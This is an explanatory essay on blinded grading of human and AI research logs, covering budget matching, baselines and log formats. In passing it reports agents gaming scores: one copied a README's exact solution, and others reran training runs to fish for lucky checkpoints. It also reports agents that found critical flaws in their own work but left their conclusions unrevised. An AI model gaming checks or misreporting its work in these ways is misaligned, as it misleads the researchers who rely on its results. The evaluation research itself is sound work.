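# Blinded grading of mixed human and AI research logs

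## What a blinded comparison of human and AI research logs is for

A blinded comparison of human and AI research logs measures how well AI agents do research. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, running code and using other tools. Human researchers and agents do the same research tasks under similar limits. The organisers put both sets of records into one format, remove anything that would reveal who did the work, and give the mixed set to experts to grade. The grades for the human records then serve as a baseline for the grades for the AI records.

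A research log, which papers on AI agents often call a trajectory, records the researcher's plans, experiments, results, interpretations, decisions and conclusions in chronological order. In the short invented log below, the task is to find out why a small language model gets worse at arithmetic after extra training on medical text, and the budget is 20 hours and $200 of computing.

- Hour 1: Two suspects. Either the learning rate is too high, or the medical text is crowding out what the model knew about numbers. Learning rate first, because it is cheap to test.
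- Hour 3: Ran three learning rates. Arithmetic fell by 14, 13 and 5 points.
- Hour 4: The rate matters but does not explain everything. One run each, so 14 against 13 means nothing.
- Hour 6: Mixed 10% arithmetic problems into the medical text. Arithmetic fell by only 2 points.
- Hour 7: Stopping here. 13 hours and $140 left.
- Conclusion: Mixing in old material fixes the problem.

An expert grading this log would look for research judgment, meaning skill in choosing what to try, reading results correctly, and deciding when to continue, change course or stop. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure much the same thing in language models, calls it "taste" and defines it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions". The remark at hour 4 would probably earn credit. The decision at hour 7 might not, since the conclusion rests on a single run and most of the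 budget remains unspent.

A reader can't tell from those six entries whether a person or an agent wrote them, and blinding keeps the reviewers from finding out. The study has a human arm, made up of logs by people, and an AI arm, made up of logs by agents. Interleaving means giving each reviewer logs from both arms in random order, rather than in one block per arm. Blinding matters for entries like the one at hour 7, because a reviewer might see stopping early as a typical machine fault in an agent but credit a doctoral student with avoiding waste.

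### Three ways to evaluate a research agent

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort most earlier evaluations into automatic scoring and blind peer review. In their own study, as in a smaller group of others, experts grade the work knowing that an AI did it.

In automatic scoring, a program measures results such as how fast a model trains or how many tests a piece of code passes. This takes little effort, is repeatable, and makes it fairly easy to add a human comparison group. RE-Bench, the set of seven AI research problems in *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, tests people and agents under the same conditions, and TasteVal, a 2026 test, scores experts and models on how efficiently they choose experiments. But automatic scores cover only what a program can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at 18 real programming tasks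 in its *Research Update* (2025) and found that agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or general untidiness.

An agent can also score well without doing any research. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 complete agent logs on 100 tasks taken from published science. In one task, the agent had to learn from training data how to solve certain differential equations, and the score was its error on new inputs. For one equation, the agent noticed that the README, the text file accompanying the task, gave the exact solution. It submitted that formula and never opened the training data. The error was close to zero, so a program that checked only the error would have awarded nearly full marks. Fei and colleagues, who had the log, classed the run as invalid.

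Blind peer review handles open-ended work better, since a human reviewer can judge a paper that no program could score. Developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences and workshops, and a few have been accepted. But conference review is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the one that was accepted.

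Conference reviewers usually see a paper without its log, which makes it much harder to judge how someone does research. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model audit the output of two open-source AI research systems for flaws such as convenient choices of benchmark and selective reporting of results. The auditor classified 51% of cases correctly when it had only the finished paper, which is about what guessing between two answers would give, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Human experts might do better or worse, but they face the same problem, because a paper reporting the best of twenty runs can look exactly like a paper reporting the only run.

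Expert grading without blinding can draw on far more knowledge of the subject, and the expert can spend days on it, but nothing prevents the expert's opinion of AI from affecting the grades. Partial blinding is possible here. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave an existing paper's author three follow-up papers, each by a different agent, in random order and without the agents' names. This protects the comparison between agents but not the comparison with human work, because the questions the author had to answer described the papers as AI-generated.

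### The shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues

Kirgis and colleagues call their method shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings or have learned them in training, and the authors have already spent months on the question.

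The team did this with two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" question was whether one can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" question called for a detector that raises an alarm when the accuracy of a model for tabular data has materially dropped on new data. For each question, the agent had six days (120 hours plus a 24-hour extension), $3,000 in API credits for its own language model use, further credits for GPUs, and full web access. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The researchers who wrote the two papers helped set the budgets, which were meant to be enough for a substantive answer.

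The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics, such as a bug in OpenClaw, and with a late rewrite for readability. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
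| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, reviewing the Personas paper, called the methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen's main objection to the TabPFN paper was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work.

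These grades are for the finished papers. To explain them, the research team read the logs itself and identified five recurring failures. First, the agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs, dropping promising hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Second, they responded uncreatively to criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, but the agents mostly answered by adding caveats. Third, they backtracked badly. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and never changed direction again. Fourth, they showed poor awareness of their resources. Both runs ended with less than half of the API budget spent, and one agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Fifth, they gradually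 neglected explicit rules, a failure called instruction drift. Both papers ran over the page limit, and the Personas agent, which had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration, settled on a method after five.

Another run on the TabPFN question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different framework, reproduced most of this. Its budget failure was the opposite, because the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

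Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was not blinded. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own method, which they had already used to answer the question, to the agent's. The team replies that the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality", and it published the reviews so that other experts could judge for themselves.

The reply defends the grades fairly convincingly. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are below even the borderline categories, and a grader would have to be very prejudiced to score an acceptable paper that low. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, although Kirgis and colleagues concede that it might have rejected anything. The reply is much less convincing as a defence of how the five failures were identified. The people reading the logs had to decide which of the many decisions made over several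 days were mistakes, and they knew that the logs were an AI's. Some of them are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The readers acknowledge that they may have more readily picked out failures that fitted their expectations.

### What a human arm would add

Hiding who wrote those two logs would not have been enough, because there was no human log to compare them with. Kirgis and colleagues twice imagine what a human would have done instead. They write that a human researcher in the TabPFN agent's position might have backtracked much earlier and more effectively, and that one with seven hours left might have spent all of them improving the paper. Both guesses are plausible but untested. The original papers offer a rough human comparison (the Personas paper had 15 visualizations in its main text and the agent had none), but their authors worked for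 much longer and used far more GPU time.

A competent doctoral student given the TabPFN question, six days, $3,000 and an obligation to hand in a paper might also settle on a direction too soon, leave money unspent, and write up a negative result for lack of time. Kirgis and colleagues note that their design gave the agent no option to abstain, which may have pushed it towards its negative result. Nobody knows how often the same reviewers would mark down a competent human log for early commitment, unused budget or weak backtracking. If they did so for 70 logs in 100, that would suggest these faults are common in research against a short deadline, whereas 5 in 100 would suggest they come from the agents. The budget finding needs this check most, because one agent lost marks for spending too little and another for spending too fast, and there is no record of how much or how fast a sensible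 person would have spent.

Much larger studies also lack human logs for comparison. Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of 800 logs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unrevised. They say a human researcher who finds a broken baseline has to fix it before publishing, though many readers will have met exceptions. All 800 logs came from agents, so the rate for people is an assumption. METR had a related problem in November 2026, when its staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Readers can't interpret that result without knowing how many human designs the same staff would have considered useful under the same conditions.

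METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives the clearest example of how much difference a human baseline can make. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code patches by AI agents and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. Without being told which were which, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. The agents' pass rate under an automatic grader was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate with maintainers. When METR divided each rate by the corresponding human rate, the gap shrank to 24.2 points. Nearly a third of the apparent shortfall therefore reflected how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were with anybody's code. METR warns against treating this as a fair contest between people and AI, because the human developers had mostly revised their patches after feedback,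 while the agents had one attempt.

The comparison could just as well make the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe look worse, if human logs from the same six days turned out to be good. Some questions don't require human logs. Whether an agent can produce a paper that NeurIPS would accept can be judged against a fixed standard, and two firm rejections are evidence on that question, though from only two papers. A comparison with humans is necessary to support the claim that agents lack some skill that researchers have, which is how most people read a list of failure modes.

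### The quantity and the steps towards it

The design estimates the difference in mean grade between the two arms, on the same tasks, with the same reviewers, and with authorship hidden. For T tasks it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\bar{A}_t - \bar{H}_t\right)$$

where $\bar{A}_t$ is the average grade of the AI logs on task t and $\bar{H}_t$ is the average grade of the human logs on that task. Suppose the AI logs average 2.0 on a six-point scale. If the human logs average 2.4, Δ is −0.4, and the agents are close to the people in the study. If the human logs average 4.5, Δ is −2.5. An evaluation with only an AI arm reports 2.0 in both cases.

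Taking the difference within each task keeps a hard task from counting against only one arm. Using the same reviewers for both arms helps control for harshness, because a reviewer who takes a point off every log takes it off both averages. Hiding authorship is meant to prevent the label effect, the change in a grade caused only by the reviewer's belief about who did the work. The same subtraction works for a single fault, such as committing too early, by comparing the shares of AI and human logs that reviewers mark down for it. But Δ is relative to the people who took part. A gap of zero against first-year students means something very different from a gap of zero against experienced researchers, and neither would show that the work was good.

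To get to Δ, a study has to go through these steps:

1. The organisers choose the tasks, recruit researchers to do them, and give people and agents comparable limits on time, computing power, money, tools and information. This is budget matching.
2. Both arms do the work and record it as they go.
3. An editor or a program puts all the logs into one form. Part of this job is style normalization, which means rewriting wording and layout so that they no longer reveal authorship while the content stays the same.
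4. The organisers interleave the logs and assign them to reviewers.
5. The reviewers grade each log by the same criteria and then guess who produced it. From the guesses the analysts compute a blinding index, a number for how far the guesses beat chance.
6. The analysts estimate Δ and its uncertainty, and check how much of it the label effect could explain.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to combine all of these steps on complete research logs. Some studies have used mixed, blinded grading on shorter or more finished documents. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) used it for research proposals, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) used it for research ideas. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI papers and 15 human ones under a double-blind protocol. The human papers came from past conferences,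 so the humans and the AI had not worked on the same task or under the same limits.

Experts have read full agent logs as well. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), 20 researchers produced 117 rankings of agent runs with access to the transcripts and code, but no human runs were included. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) includes 456 human research trajectories from 152 papers, but it scores agents on how closely they reproduce what the people did, so an agent could lose points for finding a better route. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), blind raters scored work that people had done with and without AI help, but the study had only seven participants, who reported their unaided work from memory.

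Cost is probably part of the reason for the gap. The researchers who ranked agent runs received £150 per task. Fei and colleagues found it too expensive to annotate 800 logs by hand, so they used an AI judge after checking it against human labels on 50 of the logs. A study that includes human logs must also pay skilled researchers for the days they spend producing them.

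## Giving human researchers the same tasks and budgets as AI agents

The time budget can determine whether people or agents score higher. In METR's 2024 RE-Bench study, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours. With 32 hours in total, split into separate attempts and scored by the best one, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

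With the same problems and participants, an evaluator who had picked only one of those budgets could have found a large lead for the agents, a near tie or a large lead for the experts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helps most when time is short and the expert is still reading the code. The experts gained more from each additional hour. Agents have improved so much since 2024 that experts would be unlikely to overtake them at the same point today, but anyone who includes a human comparison group still has to choose how many hours to allow.

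### How TasteVal matched the two arms

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) matched far more than the hours given to human researchers and AI agents. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two on eight AI research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can learn them in training, but they published one example that isn't in the test. The task is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. A fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text, with all nine languages counting equally.

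The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words and never writes code. A separate agent called the Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 GPU. The Coder returns the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must refuse the job rather than guess what was meant. Two other language models monitor the exchange. One rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate code, and the other stops the Coder from passing on research advice or scores on the hidden test data.

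Nobody tells the Coder whether it is working for a human or a model. This modest blinding removes one way the Coder could serve one arm better than the other, but Jaffe and Sherburn report no check on whether the Coder could guess which from the wording.

Each run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher may not stop before then, so nobody could leave half the budget unused as the agents of Kirgis and colleagues did. A model may generate any number of tokens during the run.

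The 24 human experts had done research directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before the experts started their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read up on the field and write a short literature review. At that stage, the experts had only a high-level summary of the problem. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

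| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPU limit | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Wall-clock limit | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Median time used | 67 hours worked | 48 hours by the clock |
| Coding | Same Coder | Same Coder |
| Paid reading beforehand | 4–16 hours | None |
| Attempts per task | At least 2 (24 in all) | 6 per model |
| Attempts that count | The best | The average |
| Average cost per run | $9,123 | $282 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

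### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little computing power a Researcher needs. To compare a model's run with the expert baseline on a task, they take the final score of whichever did worse, $s^*$, and ask how many GPU hours each side needed to get there:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

$C(s^*)$ is the number of GPU hours at which the side that did better first reached $s^*$, or the whole budget for the side that did worse. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1.0 at hour 20 and finishes with 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes with a score the expert reached at hour 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over a model's runs on each task and then over the tasks, so a run at twice the expert's efficiency and a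 run at half of it average out to 1.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It reached the same scores as the experts with less than half the experimental computing. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72), GPT-6 Astra (1.60) and Claude Opus 5.0 (1.29) also had multipliers above 1, but their confidence intervals include 1.

The final scores were much closer together. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Its advantage was mostly in reaching the expert's result sooner, since it didn't exceed that result by much.

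The interval understates the uncertainty in the human side of the 2.30. Jaffe and Sherburn computed it by redrawing tasks and model runs at random many times, but they kept the experts' results fixed, so it leaves out chance differences in which experts took part and how well their runs went. The comparison is also indirect. The formula stops registering improvement once a model is well past the reference, so the team scored the newest models against Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human units using models that it could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

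However, the result doesn't depend on the GPU budget in the way the RE-Bench result depended on hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short at any point from 10 GPU hours onwards, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They also found no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models with a larger GPU budget.

Having a human arm was most clearly useful in a side analysis of novelty. A language model sorted 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either: 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% changed a known part structurally. The experts didn't invent anything new with 40 GPU hours and a score to raise, so it would be odd to fault the models for the same result.

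Jaffe and Sherburn also read some of the transcripts and noticed that people and models worked differently. In the strongest human runs, the researchers first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also seldom abandoned an idea halfway, and it packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time.

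These are claims about research judgment, and the point about repeated runs is what an expert grading a log would want to know. But the transcripts were not blinded, and the comparison is between the strongest human runs and ordinary runs of a model that was not the best in the study. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report how often either group did these things. Fable 5.1 could also be worse at judging noise and still come out ahead, since checking for noise uses GPU hours. A blinded grader might give the human researchers credit for this checking even if the compute multiplier might not reflect it.

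### Why all the limits cannot be equal

A study would ideally match human researchers and AI agents on task text, prior knowledge, tools, computing power, wall-clock time, working hours, money and number of attempts. TasteVal came closer to this than most studies, and its figures show where the matching fails.

The text is the easiest part of a task to copy, but its wording can favour one side. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher no longer knew how the score worked and could not see any scores while working. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had seen only the clear version, so nobody knows whether the rewrite would have hurt their performance as much. This matters for log studies because most of their questions have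 no clear score.

Human experts and AI agents can't be given equal prior knowledge. A model has read much more of the published literature than an expert, but the expert may have years of unpublished experience of what tends to fail. Paid reading time makes up for some of the expert's gap in the literature. Keeping the tasks secret addresses a worse problem, that one side may already know the answer. For the same reason, researchers can't serve as the human arm on a question from their own unpublished paper.

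TasteVal gave the human experts and the AI agents the same tools, but the experts had more trouble using them. In the best human runs, an average of 5.6 experiments were rejected because the description broke the rules, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of all human rejections were for leaving out details. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten, so the experts were evidently learning how to write for a machine. Rejected experiments used no GPU time, but the experts spent time rewriting them. To check whether the setup handicapped models, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code and found almost no difference (0.80 against 0.84). They ran no such check for the experts, many of whom presumably prefer to look at the code when a result seems strange.

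The computing power used for experiments is easy to measure, but a model also uses computing power to think, and TasteVal doesn't cap that. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its cost rose by 53% and its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38. The interval for that factor was 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved.

Wall-clock time and working hours differ for people because they sleep. An agent can work nonstop, so 120 hours is five days. An expert who worked the median 67 hours in five days would have worked more than 13 hours a day, so the limit for experts presumably counted only working hours. If so, a person working eight hours a day had three working weeks to use the same 120 hours, plus evenings and weekends to think about the task. Under a five-day wall-clock limit, that person would have only 40 working hours, compared with the agent's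 120.

Money makes the conflict unavoidable. The cost of a run is roughly

$$\text{cost} = wh + pg + a$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $h$ the hours a person works, $p$ the price of a GPU hour, $g$ the GPU hours, and $a$ the fees for using language models, including the Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn put the wage at $119 and the GPU hour at $2.50. Forty GPU hours cost $100 for either arm, but 67 hours of an expert's time add almost $8,000, and the model has no wage.

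If both arms had $282, the cost of an Opus 5.5 run, the human arm could pay for the GPU and about an hour and a half of the expert's work, even if the Coder worked for free. If both had $9,123, the agent could make 32 attempts and use 1,280 GPU hours instead of 40. It could also spend the money on one very long bout of thinking, but then the two arms would do very different amounts of thinking. Both arms can have equal GPU hours and equal money only if an expert hour costs almost nothing or the agent spends thousands of dollars on tokens.

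Matching the number of attempts is also difficult. An agent can start the same task six times with no memory of the earlier runs, but a person remembers earlier attempts, so each independent human attempt needs a new expert and another large payment.

Organisers have to decide which limits matter for their question. A laboratory deciding whether to buy agent runs or hire a researcher should give both the same amount of money. For a study of research judgment, it seems better to equalise the computing power available for experiments, along with the task text and the information provided, because much of judgment lies in choosing which experiments to run when computing power is limited. Working hours and cost will then differ, and a grade is hard to interpret unless the study reports both.

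### The best expert against the average run

TasteVal compares the best human attempt on each task with a model's average run, which favours the humans. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two attempts scores on average $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ (about 0.56) standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three scores $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$ (about 0.85) standard deviations above it.

Suppose experts and agents perform equally well, both averaging 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The best of two experts will score 55.6 on average and the best of three 58.5, while the average agent run will still score 50. A reader who saw only those figures would conclude that the experts were better. TasteVal had 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task, so 58.5 is probably closer to its case.

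The effect on the compute multiplier depends on how much experts differ, and Jaffe and Sherburn say only that the variation was large. If one standard deviation were a factor of two in efficiency, the best of three experts would typically be about 1.8 times as efficient as a middling one. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert would then be about 4 times as efficient as the middling one. The actual baseline is stricter still, because at each score it uses whichever expert reached that score with the least compute, so different experts can supply different parts of the human curve.

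Using the best human attempt is reasonable because some recruits will have a bad week or misunderstand the task. It also makes it harder for a model to pass expert level, so the headline result for Opus 5.5 is more believable. But the score a model has to beat depends on how many people happened to try the task. The best of four experts would on average score 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two only 0.56, so tasks with more recruits are harder for the models to win.

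The same arithmetic can favour the agents. For the price of one expert run, a developer could buy 32 runs of Opus 5.5, and the best of 32 normal scores lies about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. To benefit, the developer needs a way to identify the best run. In TasteVal, a score on practice data does this automatically, and Jaffe and Sherburn tried it with up to three runs. An open-ended project has no such score, and choosing the most promising of 32 unfinished lines of work is itself a test of research judgment. If a person makes that choice, the log is no longer purely the AI arm's work.

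A study that grades logs should compare the average human grade with the average AI grade, using every human log collected. Selecting the log with the best final result would reward luck as well as skill, because a researcher can choose badly and still find something that works. If the organisers want to compare the best work, they can take the best of three logs from each arm.

### Whether the human arm may use AI

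TasteVal required experts to use AI for their code but banned it from their decisions. The ban suits a test of judgment, but many researchers now work differently. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use, but the scientists also often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, or to refine or evaluate their own questions. Because everyone in the sample had signed up for ChatGPT, the study can't show how common this is among scientists generally. For those who do work this way, a ban takes away help with the decisions that the graders would be judging.

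Banning AI also affects who signs up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe METR's repeat of an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. The original, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. In the new experiment, which began in August 2025, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Becker and colleagues concluded that the new data did not reliably show AI's current effect, and METR (2026) thinks the study was probably missing the most active adopters of AI.

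A human arm without AI would face the same problem. People willing to join might be older, more sceptical of AI or less busy than the rest of their field, and it's hard to say whether these differences would make their logs better or worse.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided this by letting everyone use AI. The organisers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model extra training) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

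The pilot compares two assistants, so it can't show whether people are better researchers than agents, and it covers only one task, which a program can score. But if the speed-up is roughly right, switching to a newer assistant nearly halves the time a person needs, so the baseline for "a human with AI" depends on the assistant. A study that allows AI has to use one fixed model and name it, and its baseline will go out of date when people switch to the next one.

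Hours also become harder to measure. Becker and colleagues found their records of time per task unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, since a person may start three jobs and answer email while the agents work. METR's pilot counted active human time, which helps, but the agent's working time then needs a separate limit.

Two human arms seem best if the budget allows, one in which researchers make research decisions without AI and one in which they use a named AI assistant. The unassisted arm is for comparing the agents' judgment with that of humans, while the assisted arm gives a closer estimate of what a laboratory would lose or gain by handing a project to an agent.

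### A finished method as the human reference

Some evaluations avoid the cost of new human attempts by using a published human result for comparison. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU hours to devise a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The human reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

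Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% at equal training time and without the parts that fell outside the task. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

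GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in TasteVal, where its final results averaged 0.92 on a scale where the best expert scores 1. It therefore reached about nine tenths of the human reference in one study and less than a sixth in the other. The tasks were different, and the lack of internet access may have hurt its performance. The human references also differed in kind. People in TasteVal worked on a set problem with 40 GPU hours, and none of them invented anything, while SDPO is an invention that was chosen for publication after it had worked.

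A published method is the best of an unknown number of attempts, because nobody counts the ideas its authors dropped or the other groups who worked on the problem and found nothing worth writing up. Its authors also didn't have to stay within 3,000 GPU hours. If Epoch AI gave ten capable teams the same brief and computers, and no knowledge of SDPO, perhaps one would match it, or perhaps none would. Without that experiment, we can use the 15% figure to judge how far the model was from a good published result, but we learn very little about how far it was from a typical researcher.

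For some purposes, the distance to a good published result is the right measure. A company that hopes to automate research needs methods as good as SDPO, no matter how rarely people find them. In InnovationEval, newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still fell short of SDPO's score, as did a model that was given the paper's text. Luck in finding ideas can't explain this result, so the models also had trouble carrying out the idea. A human comparison would still help here, because people often fail to reproduce a published result on the first attempt.

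A finished method is even less useful when experts grade logs, because it normally comes with a paper and some code but not a full record of failed attempts. Reviewers can't compare an agent's failed attempts with unrecorded human ones.

### Recruiting people whose logs are worth grading

TasteVal's 24 human attempts cost about $219,000, or $9,123 each. Shorter tasks would be cheaper, but RE-Bench suggests that short budgets put people at a disadvantage. Reviewers can also hardly judge when a researcher should change course if the project lasts only an afternoon.

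Expertise has to fit the task closely. A specialist in computer vision may be a beginner at choosing text for a language model, and that person's log would be a weak baseline despite their credentials. The same caution applies to any finding that models did worse than humans, including the result from METR's judgment tasks, reported by Newsroom America, that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Organisers can reduce the problem by fixing the entry requirements before recruitment and randomly assigning tasks among the people who qualify for them. They can then report grades separately for groups such as doctoral students and senior researchers.

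Motivation is harder to match. A researcher working on their own idea may think about it for months, and their career may depend on the outcome. Someone hired for two weeks has neither that interest in the idea nor that stake in the result. An agent does whatever its instructions and training lead it to do, and an instruction to use the entire budget is easy to add.

The way a study pays people can create the faults that reviewers look for. A flat fee per task gives a busy expert a reason to stop early, and the log will then show a promising line of work dropped for no scientific reason. Hourly pay gives the same expert a reason to keep going after the question is settled. A bonus for the final score encourages people to put the score ahead of good research. Hourly pay up to a fixed limit, plus a bonus based on the reviewers' grades, would at least reward what the study is meant to measure.

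Some human researchers will give up partway, and if the organisers discard their logs, the human arm will include only the experts for whom things went well. Agents drop out too. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and rescored all the models and the experts on the other seven tasks, which hardly changed the result (2.25 for Opus 5.5 instead of 2.30). A log study should set a similar rule for both arms before the work begins and keep any abandoned log that is long enough to grade.

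In TasteVal, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and recruiting two dozen specialists can easily take longer than that. The median model run took only 48 hours, so organisers who collect the human logs first, keep the tasks secret and run the agents last can at least compare people with current models.

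## Recording the work and putting both kinds of log in one form

The software that runs an AI agent automatically saves every command, its output and much of the reasoning the model writes in between. Human researchers do a lot of their thinking away from the keyboard. A researcher may drop an idea on the walk home or settle a doubt by asking a colleague, and the notebook will contain only "tried lower lr, no good". Reviewers given both records unedited would know at once which was which. They would probably also find more judgment in the agent's log, just because more of the agent's reasoning is written down.

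Organisers therefore have to get more of the human work recorded, and then rewrite both kinds of log in one form. Either step can change what the reviewers are supposed to grade.

### Capturing human work as it happens

Screen recording requires the least effort from the researcher. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used it in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* to compare people and agents on 16 office tasks, such as analysing stock data or designing a company's web page. They hired three professionals per task and gave the same tasks to four AI agents. A recording tool saved each person's mouse and keyboard actions, with a screenshot at every action.

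The average human record contained 5,831 actions. Merging runs of keystrokes and scrolls cut this to 981, while the average agent log had about 34 steps. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because an agent can write a whole file in one action. Still, screen recording makes the human log the longer one, which reverses the usual mismatch. The human log still contains few reasons for the actions. Wang and colleagues mention people clicking on blank parts of the screen out of hesitation or anxiety, and a reviewer could learn little from those clicks.

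To make the records comparable, the team converted both into workflows, which are sequences of steps, each with a goal stated in plain language. A program first cuts the recording wherever the screen changes sharply, for instance from a browser to a code editor. A language model then merges neighbouring pieces that have the same purpose, so that widening a column, bolding a header and adding borders become one step of formatting a spreadsheet. The model then writes a goal for each step, for groups of steps, and so on up to the whole task. Agent logs go through the same procedure.

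A language model also checked the output. It rated the actions as matching the stated goal in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps, and rated 83.8% of human steps and 98.1% of agent steps as distinct from their neighbours. Manual checks mostly agreed. The human workflows still contained more repetitive steps after going through the same converter, which is a problem for blinding because a reviewer could learn to spot the repetition.

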